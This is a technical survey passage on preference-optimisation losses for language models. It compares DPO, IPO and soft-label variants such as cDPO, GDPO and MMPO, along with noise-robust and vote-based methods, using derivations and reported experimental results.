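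No real training run reaches an infinite gap, because the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as the gap widens, so the gap on a single pair would grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that public datasets with one label per pair meet the conditions for the problem, and that the exact minimiser of the DPO loss then doesn't depend on the reference model. They attribute the reference model's remaining influence in practice to limits on training, such as early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). With labels of this kind, then, how close a DPO model stays to its starting point depends largely on how long and how fast it trains, and β matters less than the formula suggests.

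### False certainty from a few labels

Few preferences are unanimous, but small samples make them look unanimous. Suppose that 80% of raters would prefer response A to response B. If one rater compares them, the label implies 100% support for one response, and one time in five that response is B. If three raters compare them, all three agree with probability $0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.52$. Even ten raters all agree about 11% of the time.

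Single labels can still average out across similar pairs. If a dataset contains a hundred such pairs and the model cannot tell them apart, about 80 of the labels will favour one kind of response, and the DPO loss will be lowest at the correct gap of 1.39. This averaging fails when the model has enough parameters to fit each pair separately. Azar and colleagues expected this problem to matter most for language models, because there are so many possible prompts and responses that the data rarely repeat.

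Majority voting removes this safeguard. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and a large panel votes on each pair. A will win almost every vote, so the dataset records 100 to 0 where opinion is 60 to 40. A larger panel identifies the more popular response more reliably, but fitting its label still requires an infinite reward gap instead of 0.41. Similar pairs cannot correct the error because their votes go the same way. Keeping the vote counts would preserve the split in opinion, and some losses can use the counts as soft labels.

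### A general objective

Azar and colleagues traced the problem to one component of a more general objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that the dataset's responses were drawn from, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. The objective rewards a model for writing responses that people prefer to those in the dataset, and $\Psi$ sets the size of the reward for each preference probability.

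Setting $\Psi$ to the logit, $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, recovers RLHF and DPO. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the logit of $p(y \succ y')$ is $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$, the reward in the RLHF objective, minus a constant.

The logit has no upper limit. It increases by 0.41 when the probability rises from 50% to 60%, by about the same amount when it rises from 99% to 99.3%, and without bound as it approaches 100%. The KL penalty is too small to offset this. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, moving all of it onto one of them adds a penalty of only 0.69β.

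IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation) uses the simplest bounded alternative, the identity function $\Psi(q) = q$. The first term of the objective is then the probability that the model's response is preferred to one from the dataset. It can't exceed 1, so a large enough β always outweighs it. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption, because it uses preference probabilities directly, without converting them to reward scores.

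### From the identity to a squared loss

Let $w(y)$ be the average chance that response $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. With the identity, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting one response's from another's cancels the normalising constant, as in the derivation of DPO. At the optimum, the reward gap $u$ between any two responses therefore equals $w(y) - w(y')$, the difference between their average win rates, which is at most 1.

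Training towards this directly would mean minimising the average of $\big(u - (w(y) - w(y'))\big)^2$, but the average win rates are unknown. The data contain only a label $I$, equal to 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. Azar and colleagues proved that replacing the unknown difference with $I$ changes the loss only by a constant. The substitution is correct only on average, not for individual pairs, and it requires both responses in a pair to be drawn independently from $\mu$.

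Every labelled pair can then count twice, once in the order winner–loser with $I = 1$ and once in reverse with $I = 0$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(u-1)^2 + u^2\big] = \big(u - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss, with its target gap of ½.

False certainty affects this loss too, but only to a limited extent. If a pair had many labels and a share $q$ of them favoured one response, the best gap for that pair would be $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$. For an 80% preference, the best gap is 0.3, and replacing the many labels with a single one for the preferred response raises it to 0.5. The same change raises DPO's best gap from 1.39 to infinity.

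### Two responses, then three

Azar and colleagues illustrated the difference with two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and equally common in the dataset. Raters always prefer the first. Its average win rate is 0.75, because half of its opponents are copies of itself, against which it scores 0.5. The second has an average win rate of 0.25. The gap between the two rates is 0.5, so IPO gives the first response a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$.

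| β | Winner's probability, DPO | Winner's probability, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

DPO's solution is (1, 0) in every row. IPO's solution stays close to the reference model's 50–50 split when β is large and approaches (1, 0) when β is small.

They also ran both losses on sampled labels. The "model" was a list of three numbers, one per response, which a softmax function turned into probabilities. The dataset held three comparisons that formed a total ordering: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps at several values of β and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. DPO put all the probability on A at every β. IPO did not do this when the penalty was strong. For a uniform reference model, the IPO formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

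The experiment confirms the algebra when training can run until it converges. It doesn't show how close a language model gets to the same end point in one or two passes over its data. Azar and colleagues thought that the opposite case, a response that never wins, would be much more common in real data. Most responses appear in only one pair, and about half of these lost that comparison. The minimum of the DPO loss gives them zero probability because of one rater's opinion.

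### How a separate reward model helps

RLHF also uses the logit, so in theory it should fail in the same way. Azar and colleagues suggested that it holds up better because its reward model is underfitted. Engineers regularise the reward model and stop training it early, which keeps the reward gap for a one-sided pair finite. The KL penalty in the second stage can then keep the losing response's probability above zero. If the reward model stops at a gap of 3 and the reference model is indifferent between the two responses, the losing response keeps a probability of 5% at β = 1 and 27% at β = 3. DPO loses this protection because it merges the two stages.

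By this account, the protection comes from underfitting rather than from having a second network. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' point that a reward model trained to the minimum of its loss would also have infinite gaps.

Fisch and colleagues tested a way to restore the reward model without reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model on the preference pairs, recorded the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and then trained the language model to match those gaps with a squared loss. They compared this method, called distillation, with DPO and IPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Another reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. When that share was 50% or less, all the distilled versions beat DPO and IPO.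 When it was above 60%, the simplest distilled version did best. On unselected helpfulness data the advantage was small. Distillation from a single reward model won 65.6% of comparisons with the starting model, and DPO won 64.2%.

These results support keeping a reward model, but they are weaker evidence for the infinite-gap explanation, because IPO also has finite targets and still performed worse than distillation. The reward model's advantage may come partly from setting a separate target gap for each pair, whereas IPO uses a target of ½ for every pair.

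### The limits of IPO

IPO's fixed target limits how much it can correct the reference model's errors. In the pair worked through at the start, the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 15 higher than the preferred one. At β = 0.1, IPO's target reward gap of ½ shifts this difference by only 5, so a model with zero IPO loss on the pair would still make the rejected response about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues showed in their study of ranking accuracy that the ranking stays wrong whenever the reference model's error exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. Correcting the ranking here would require β below about 0.033. DPO can overcome an error this large because its reward gap can keep growing, which is also why it treats one label as proof.

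Adding evidence that one response is better than another can also reduce its lead under IPO. Fisch and colleagues considered a dataset in which A beats B and B beats C. IPO gives each pair a gap of ½, so A leads C by 1. Adding the comparison "A beats C" reduces that lead to ⅔, because the new pair also has a target of ½. IPO's objective calls for a lead of ⅔ when all three responses are equally common, since A's average win rate is then 5/6 and C's is 1/6. The lead of 1 arises because the original dataset never compared A with C, which breaks the assumption that the responses in a pair are independent draws.

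The optimum depends on sampling even when that assumption holds. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that for any fixed way of sampling responses, there are preferences for which IPO fails to rank the majority's favourite first. Suppose A beats both B and C with 51% of the vote, while B beats C with 99%. If all three are equally common, A's average win rate is 0.51 and B's is 0.66, so IPO ranks B first although a majority prefers A to either alternative. A comes first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the sampled responses. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, IPO gets the order right under any sampling that includes every response.

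When the data omit some responses, the loss no longer has a unique solution. Azar and colleagues gave an example with three possible responses, only two of which are in the dataset. The IPO loss fixes the ratio between those two but does not constrain the third. If the first always beats the second and β is 1, a model with probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.0062, 0.0038 and 0.99. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism, that IPO controls the ratio between two responses but not how far either one moves from the reference model. Missing responses are normal for language models, because any dataset leaves out nearly everything a model could write. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, who include several of IPO's inventors, acknowledged in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online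 Preference Optimisation* (2024) that training on fixed data can produce models that favour responses outside the dataset and still have a low loss. They proposed a version of IPO that samples new responses during training.

The original paper contained no experiments on language models, which its authors left to future work. Later comparisons have been mixed:

- Kim and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback and scored it on MT-bench, where GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. DPO raised the score from 6.84 to 7.40, while IPO lowered it to 6.50.

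- Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and used AlpacaEval 2, which has a GPT-4 model compare answers with its own and adjusts the win rate for length. The starting model scored 4.0%, IPO 13.3% and DPO 16.7%.

Both results favour DPO, though neither is conclusive. A poorly chosen β could account for part of IPO's deficit; Hu and colleagues used 0.5 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO. They warn that the squared loss can make training unstable because its gradient has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommends IPO when labels are noisy, when DPO is visibly overfitting or when training needs several epochs. That advice follows from the theory, but the guide does not test it.

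IPO's best result so far is that its performance declined less than DPO's on Reddit summaries. It still declined even though IPO sets a finite target for every pair, so infinite gaps cannot be the only cause of over-optimisation.

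## Training on graded labels

Graded labels allow a separate target gap for each pair, whereas IPO sets one for all pairs. A soft label $\hat p$ estimates the probability that a rater would prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. By convention $y_w$ is the more likely winner, so $\hat p$ is at least 0.5. Using binary labels amounts to setting $\hat p = 1$ for every pair.

### Where soft labels come from

The most direct source is a vote. If seven raters out of ten choose the same response, its label is 0.7. With few raters, though, raw vote shares bring back the false certainty of binary labels, because three unanimous votes give a label of 1. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, avoid this by adding $c$ imaginary votes to each side:

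$$\hat p = \frac{v_w + c}{v_w + v_l + 2c}$$

where $v_w$ and $v_l$ are the votes for the two responses. With $c = 1$, a single vote gives a label of 0.67, three unanimous votes give 0.80 and ten give 0.92. A vote of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. No finite number of votes produces a label of 1, so the target gap stays finite.

Graded labels can also come from ratings. In Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), Kim, Seo and colleagues set the label $\hat p = \sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two responses' ratings and $\gamma$ is a scale that they tuned for accuracy on held-out pairs. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a lead of one point gives a label of 0.62 and a lead of four points gives 0.88. Cho and colleagues treat $2^{\text{score}}$ as a number of votes, which gives nearly the same formula with $\gamma = \log 2$, or about 0.69.

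An AI rater can also supply a probability directly. For *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, which of two responses was better. They converted the model's log-probabilities for the answers "(1)" and "(2)" into probabilities that sum to one. Because AI raters tend to favour one position, they repeated the question with the responses swapped and averaged the results. A response that scores 0.9 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second gets a label of 0.7. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) list other options, such as asking an AI rater the same question several times or applying the Bradley–Terry formula to a reward model's scores.

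Labels from these sources can look alike but mean different things. A vote share measures how much people disagree, whereas token probabilities measure how unsure one model is. An AI rater can be confident about a pair on which people are evenly split.

### Three losses for a soft label

Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the DPO loss for the recorded winner with the DPO loss for the opposite result:

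$$-\hat p\,\log\sigma(u) - (1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-u)$$

The cDPO gradient pushes the reward gap $u$ upwards with weight $\hat p - \sigma(u)$. This weight is zero when the predicted preference $\sigma(u)$ equals the label $\hat p$, at a gap of $\log(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$. Above that gap, the gradient pushes $u$ back down. Eric Mitchell proposed cDPO in a 2023 note with one constant label for all pairs, such as 0.9, and some papers use the name only for that version. Other researchers, including Furuta and colleagues, give each pair its own label.

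When the labels are raw vote shares and every pair has the same number of votes, cDPO is the same as ordinary DPO on the separate votes. For example, a pair with seven votes for one response and three for the other can enter the dataset seven times in one order and three times in the reverse order.

Conservative IPO adjusts the target of IPO's squared loss:

$$\big(u - (\hat p - \tfrac12)\big)^2$$

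The target gap runs from 0 for an even split to IPO's usual ½ for a unanimous preference, and the weight is $2(\hat p - \tfrac12 - u)$. *C2-DPO* (2025) treats IPO itself as a soft-label method that gives every pair the label σ(½), about 0.62. cDPO with that label would have the same target gap of ½.

Geometric-averaged DPO (GDPO) is the method that Furuta and colleagues introduced. It replaces the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(y_w)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_l)^{1-\hat p}$, and swaps the weights for the rejected response. Both the trained model and the reference model get this treatment. Taking logarithms turns the weights into multipliers, and the gap between the two averages comes to $(2\hat p - 1)$ times the original gap. The loss is therefore

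$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,u\big)$$

with weight $(2\hat p-1)\,\sigma\big(-(2\hat p-1)u\big)$. (The averages would need normalising constants to be proper probabilities, but Furuta and colleagues treat these as fixed and drop them.) The same idea applied to IPO, called GIPO, multiplies the squared loss by $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ and leaves the target at ½.

For a pair with a label of 0.7, the losses compare as follows. The pushes are shown without the factor β that DPO, cDPO and GDPO share.

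| Loss | Target gap | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = 0.85 | Push at u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (label rounded up to 1) | infinite | up, 0.5 | up, 0.30 | up, 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.85 | up, 0.2 | none | down, 0.28 |
| Conservative IPO | 0.2 | up, 0.4 | down, 1.3 | down, 7.6 |
| GDPO | infinite | up, 0.2 | up, 0.17 | up, 0.07 |

cDPO and GDPO start with the same push, but only cDPO has somewhere to stop. GDPO has no finite target for any label above 0.5, so it slows the growth of the gap without bounding it, and the problem of infinite gaps remains in theory. Past a gap of about 2, GDPO even pushes this pair harder than DPO does. Multiplying the gap by $2\hat p - 1$ has the same effect as giving the pair a smaller β of its own, so the loss flattens out later.

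Furuta and colleagues derived a bound on how far GDPO falls short of the best model, and this bound is tighter than the one for DPO. The derivation assumes that GDPO's gaps equal DPO's multiplied by $2\hat p - 1$. This is about right for the first few updates, but when a GDPO model and a DPO model have the same loss on a pair, GDPO's gap is larger than DPO's by a factor of $1/(2\hat p - 1)$.

The two losses also treat ties differently. When the label is 0.5, GDPO ignores the pair, while cDPO pulls the gap back towards zero. Furuta and colleagues consider this update unnecessary, but it could equally count as useful regularisation, since a gap of zero means the odds between the two responses are the same as in the reference model.

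### Tests with simulated labels

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small model from the same family as their rater, PaLM 2-L, on Reddit summaries, the Helpful and Harmless halves of Anthropic's dataset, and Plasma Plan, a set of everyday tasks with step-by-step plans. When PaLM 2-L relabelled the original Reddit and Helpful pairs, most labels were close to 0.5 or above 0.95. To get more labels in between, they paired the preferred responses with new ones written by PaLM 2-L. For Plasma Plan, they paired human-written plans with PaLM 2-L's, producing about 60,000 pairs. The binary methods used the same labels, rounded to the more likely winner.

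PaLM 2-L then judged the trained models' responses against GPT-4's. These are the win rates:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpful | Harmless | Plasma Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.8% | 5.7% | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| DPO | 4.0% | 16.2% | 41.0% | 66.2% |
| cDPO | 3.8% | 16.1% | 39.5% | 35.7% |
| GDPO | 4.7% | 19.8% | 43.3% | 72.4% |
| IPO | 5.0% | 21.7% | 43.4% | 31.5% |
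| Conservative IPO | 4.4% | 18.2% | 44.8% | 30.4% |
| GIPO | 5.3% | 21.9% | 51.9% | 31.8% |

GDPO beat DPO on all four datasets. The methods differed most on Plasma Plan, where cDPO lost most of the gain that DPO had made. After Furuta and colleagues removed every Plasma Plan pair with a label of 0.8 or more, GDPO still had a win rate of 72.4%, compared with 67.6% for DPO and 44.6% for cDPO.

These win rates count a narrow win as a full one. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead gives 54.3% for DPO, 45.5% for cDPO and 55.9% for GDPO on Plasma Plan, so GDPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 6 points to less than 2. The two methods were also close on the original pairs, which have more extreme labels. On Helpful, GDPO's win rate was 18.6% and DPO's was 17.9%. On Reddit summaries, DPO was slightly ahead, with 6.7% against GDPO's 6.4%.

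IPO, which doesn't use soft labels, beat GDPO on the Helpful data but barely improved the starting model on Plasma Plan. Furuta and colleagues took IPO's β from earlier recommendations, using 1.0 for the first three datasets and 0.1 for Plasma Plan, and a poor setting could explain the weak result on Plasma Plan.

GDPO also needed a new β, because its factor of $2\hat p - 1$ shrinks every update. Furuta and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.3 on all the datasets except Reddit summaries, where they used 0.5 for both methods. At β = 0.3, the first update on a pair labelled 0.95 has a weight of 0.135, compared with 0.05 for DPO at β = 0.1, while a pair labelled 0.55 has a weight of only 0.015. The larger β therefore concentrates training on clear preferences, which they call implicit filtering. When they tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 on Plasma Plan, GDPO did best at 0.3 and DPO at 0.1. They tried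 nothing below 0.1, so DPO might have done even better with a smaller β.

A more serious limit of the experiments is that PaLM 2-L labelled the training pairs without any human votes, wrote one side of them and judged the results. A method that matches its preferences more closely would therefore score higher even if people saw no improvement. People agreed with PaLM 2-L on 81.3% of 861 pairs of plans, a rate similar to those of other AI judges. The differences between GDPO and DPO were statistically significant across prompts, but each setting had only one training run. Furuta and colleagues also repeated the Plasma Plan comparison with Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the three methods ranked in the same order.

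### Good predictions and poor plans

Furuta and colleagues blame cDPO's poor results on objective mismatch. They used the models trained on Plasma Plan to predict which of two plans the AI rater would prefer. DPO's implicit reward was right on 94.0% of pairs like those in its training data, but on only 61.6% when one of the plans came from GPT-4 and 66.3% when one came from GPT-3.5. cDPO was the most accurate on average, followed by GDPO and then DPO, even though cDPO wrote the worst plans.

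They illustrate their proposed mechanism with a simulation of 100 actions whose rewards rose linearly. They drew 500,000 training examples clustered around actions 20 and 70, fitted a reward function with each loss, and calculated the policy it implied. cDPO matched the preferences accurately, but its most probable action lay in a low-reward region because the data were dense there. DPO and GDPO put their probability on high-reward actions.

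Suppose, for example, that the reference model writes a mediocre response three times as often as a good one, and that 70% of raters prefer the good one. At β = 1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of the good response by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The mediocre response is still more probable, so the model will write it if it always chooses its most probable response.

This mismatch arises from the original objective, which penalises movement away from the reference model. cDPO finds the optimum of that objective. DPO overshoots it by treating a 70% preference as certain, and here the overshoot helps. A smaller β would also help. At β = 0.5, the odds of the good response would rise by a factor of 5.4, making it the more probable one.

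The choice of β for cDPO on Plasma Plan therefore matters, and Furuta and colleagues set it to 0.1, the value they used for DPO. In the example pair at the start, the reference model's log-probability was 15 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one. With a label of 0.7 and β = 0.1, cDPO closes at most 8.5 of that difference. Reversing the ranking would take a β below about 0.056. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the loss is flawed or the penalty was too strong.

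*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives more direct support for objective mismatch. It constructs two models and compares them using fresh responses and exact preference probabilities, so noisy labels and stale data can't explain the difference in their results. The model with the better DPO loss wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, and the one with the worse loss wins 67%.

During training, DPO sharply lowered the log-probabilities of both responses relative to the reference model, while its reward gap kept widening. cDPO lowered them least, and GDPO was in between, with a moderate rise in the reward gap. Furuta and colleagues conclude that GDPO suppresses over-optimisation. They argue that a fall in the preferred response's probability need not matter in open-ended writing, because better responses may lie outside the dataset. But the reward gap is only indirect evidence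 of over-optimisation, and they did not trace win rates against KL divergence.

Another experiment tested GDPO in online training, where the model writes two new plans for each prompt and then receives a label for them, either from a separate reward model or from the implicit reward of the model being trained. GDPO did best with both sources of labels. DPO did especially badly with the implicit reward, probably because rounding the labels turned the model's own weak guesses into certainties.

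### Matching the gap to the ratings

Kim, Seo and colleagues had more success with the loss that failed on Plasma Plan. MMPO uses the cDPO loss with a label of σ(γm), so the target gap for each pair is simply γ times the difference in ratings. They trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated each response from 1 to 10, and on a sample of 55,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) dataset, which consists of Reddit comments with scores from users' votes. These are the MT-bench scores:

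| Model and data | Before | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

On the Reddit votes, DPO made the 7B model worse and MMPO improved it. The gains on UltraFeedback are too small to be strong evidence. When Kim, Seo and colleagues dropped only the tied pairs, 6% of that dataset, DPO's score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Removing so little data should hardly affect the score, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between single runs could easily be chance.

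Giving each pair its own label seems to matter. On UltraFeedback, cDPO with a constant label of 0.9 or 0.8 scored 7.12, below plain DPO. Discarding pairs with similar ratings did not help there either, but it helped on the noisier Reddit data.

In the third epoch of training on UltraFeedback, DPO's reward gap on validation pairs jumped and its MT-bench score dropped, while MMPO's gap stayed moderate and its score rose. A third epoch can cause ordinary overfitting as well as over-optimisation. Kim, Seo and colleagues found a similar difference when they used separate reward models to pick the best of $n$ responses. Quality peaked at $n = 64$ with standard training but was still rising at $n = 256$ with soft labels.

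The scale γ may explain why this loss beat DPO here but lost on Plasma Plan. Tuning γ stretches or shrinks all the target gaps, much as changing β would, and Furuta and colleagues' version of cDPO had no such adjustment.

### Labels flipped at random

Some losses start from a different assumption, that each pair has a correct label and that the recorded one is wrong with a known probability $\varepsilon$. Robust DPO, by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), corrects for the errors. As *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) sets it out, the loss is

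$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. Its formula is much like that of cDPO with $\hat p = 1-\varepsilon$, apart from one sign. However, cDPO shrinks the gap because it is meant to reproduce the noisy preferences, whereas robust DPO enlarges it because it is meant to recover the cleaner preferences behind them. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, robust DPO's push is 1.25 at a gap of zero and stays above 0.75 however wide the gap becomes. The correction works when flipped and unflipped labels on similar pairs can offset each other. On a pair that the model can fit separately, the loss has no minimum, which makes the problem of infinite gaps worse than in DPO.

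ROPO, also from 2024, gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's own ranking. In the form that Furuta and colleagues tested, its loss is $\alpha\,\sigma(-u) - \gamma\log\sigma(u)$, with α = 2 and γ = 0.1 (this γ is unrelated to the one in MMPO). The push is $\sigma(-u)\,(\gamma + \alpha\,\sigma(u))$. At a gap of −4, where the model ranks the labelled loser well above the winner, the push is 0.13, compared with 0.98 for DPO. ROPO treats such a pair as a probable labelling error, so the model learns slowly when the label is right and its own ranking is badly wrong. On Plasma Plan, ROPO won 64.1% against GPT-4, slightly less than DPO. Adding geometric averaging raised this to 67.1%.

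Soft labels appear to give little protection against flipped labels. Furuta and colleagues flipped 30% of the Plasma Plan labels and measured win rates against PaLM 2-L. DPO fell from 83.2% to 79.6%, GDPO from 85.5% to 81.1% and cDPO from 76.0% to 70.6%. GDPO still had the highest win rate, but it fell slightly more than DPO's.

Kim, Verma and colleagues allowed for errors in the soft labels themselves. Their method, DPO-PRO, shifts each label towards the response the model currently rates lower, by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where ρ sets the degree of caution, and then applies the cDPO loss. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.7 becomes 0.56 while the model rates the preferred response higher, and the target gap falls from 0.85 to 0.22. Binary labels do not shift, so the method reduces to DPO for them.

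The DPO-PRO experiments trained a small model, Phi-3-mini, on UltraFeedback with labels from a reward model, mixing in the reversed label at 30% or 60%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO beat every version of DPO-PRO with clean labels (43.8% to 43.2% at best) and at 30% noise (36.2% to 35.2%). DPO-PRO led only at 60% noise, by 29.0% to 27.0%. At that rate a unanimous preference becomes a 40% one, so the labels on average favour the worse response, and any method that learns less from them will look better. In a second task, writing reward functions for a public-health programme, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% with clean labels to 63.9% with 30% noise. Noisier labels should not improve a model, so that result is weak evidence of robustness.

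### Human votes

Cho and colleagues tested vote-based labels against most of these alternatives on the SHP data. They trained LLaMA 7B for one epoch with β = 0.1, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its answers to 805 general prompts with those of the starting model:

| Method | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| cDPO, constant label 0.9 | 35.0% | 25.0% |
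| cDPO, constant label 0.7 | 52.1% | 45.2% |
| cDPO loss, labels from votes | 55.4% | 49.6% |
| IPO | 51.9% | 48.5% |
| Conservative IPO, labels from votes | 51.7% | 49.7% |

DPO made the model much worse, and its reward gap kept growing throughout training. With vote-based labels, the gap levelled off and the damage disappeared. But IPO and a constant label of 0.7, which ignores the votes, each achieved most of the same improvement. Using the votes raised the win rate about 3 points above the constant label's, or 4 after adjusting for length. These results suggest that having a finite target matters a great deal, and somewhat more than having an accurate one. After adjusting for length, even the best method only roughly matched the starting model.

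DPO did no such damage with the smaller Pythia 2.8B. Vote-based labels improved on DPO's 55.9% by only about one point, which is within the margin of error. Robust DPO's poor results are consistent with its tendency to enlarge gaps, though Cho and colleagues had to write their own implementation of it.

Reddit votes are also an imperfect measure of preference. Users vote on comments one at a time, so scores of 15 and 14 do not mean that 29 people compared the two comments. Scores depend on how many people saw each comment, and jokes can outscore useful answers.

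Several people judged each pair in the MultiPref dataset, which makes it closer to a real vote. *RE-PO* (2025) uses it to estimate how reliable each of 227 annotators is and adjusts the training signal accordingly. Compared with DPO, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The result supports keeping individual judgements, but it does not test plain vote shares, because the method gives some annotators more weight than others.

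Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels, though for separate reward models instead of DPO. On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority labels was more accurate on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but less accurate on another benchmark (57.1% against 59.3%). On HelpSteer3, a larger set of human judgements, the model trained on vote shares was slightly more accurate on both benchmarks.

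The difference grew when Fang and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-3.2-1B against the MultiPref reward models and scored the results with a larger reward model. Quality soon declined with the reward model trained on majority labels, but held up better with the one trained on vote shares. The two had performed about equally well at choosing the best of several finished responses. Vote shares alone may not be enough, because quality also declined quickly with a more flexible reward model that also predicted a variance for each response.

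With only a few raters per pair, averaging their votes may be no better than training on each vote separately. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the two approaches in image classification. When each image had few annotations, training on separate votes did slightly better in all 12 conditions, though no difference was statistically significant. For preference data, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience, since cDPO on vote shares and DPO on separate votes minimise the same average loss.

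## Checking the assumptions behind the loss

DPO can train a worse model even when vote shares are measured perfectly. Its derivation assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately, and that one set of reward scores describes all raters. Neither assumption holds in practice, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not help.

### When the model cannot represent the best policy

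A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so an update that makes one response more probable changes many others too. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does under this limit. Each setting of the weights implies a preference probability $p_\theta$ for every pair of responses, and DPO picks the setting that minimises

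$$\sum_{y,y'} n(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y')\,\|\,p_\theta(y \succ y')\big)$$

where $p^*$ is the true preference probability and $n$ is the number of times the dataset compares the pair. If some setting reproduces every true probability, the sum is zero there and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the model has to compromise, and the counts decide which pairs it fits well.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. At β = 1, comparisons of A with B fit best at θ = −0.5, comparisons of B with C at −2, and comparisons of A with C at +1. θ should be negative, because that favours B, which has the highest reward, but it will be positive if enough of the data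 compares A with C.

| Comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Method | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Reference model | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO-Positive | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |
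| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.03 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With the lopsided counts, DPO, IPO and DPO-Positive (a variant that penalises falls in the preferred response's probability) all ranked A above B and lowered the average reward. With balanced counts, DPO and IPO ranked B first and raised the average reward. The failure can therefore occur even with clean labels, good optimisation and no missing responses. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not have ended with a lower average reward than the reference model, because it could always have stayed at the reference model.

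The average reward here falls from the first update, whereas over-optimised language models usually improve before they decline. Limited capacity may add to their decline, but it does not explain why they improve first.

AuxDPO, the proposed fix, gives each response in the dataset an adjustable offset δ and trains the offsets along with the model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u + \delta_w - \delta_l\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\Big\|\,\text{average of } \delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big\|^2$$

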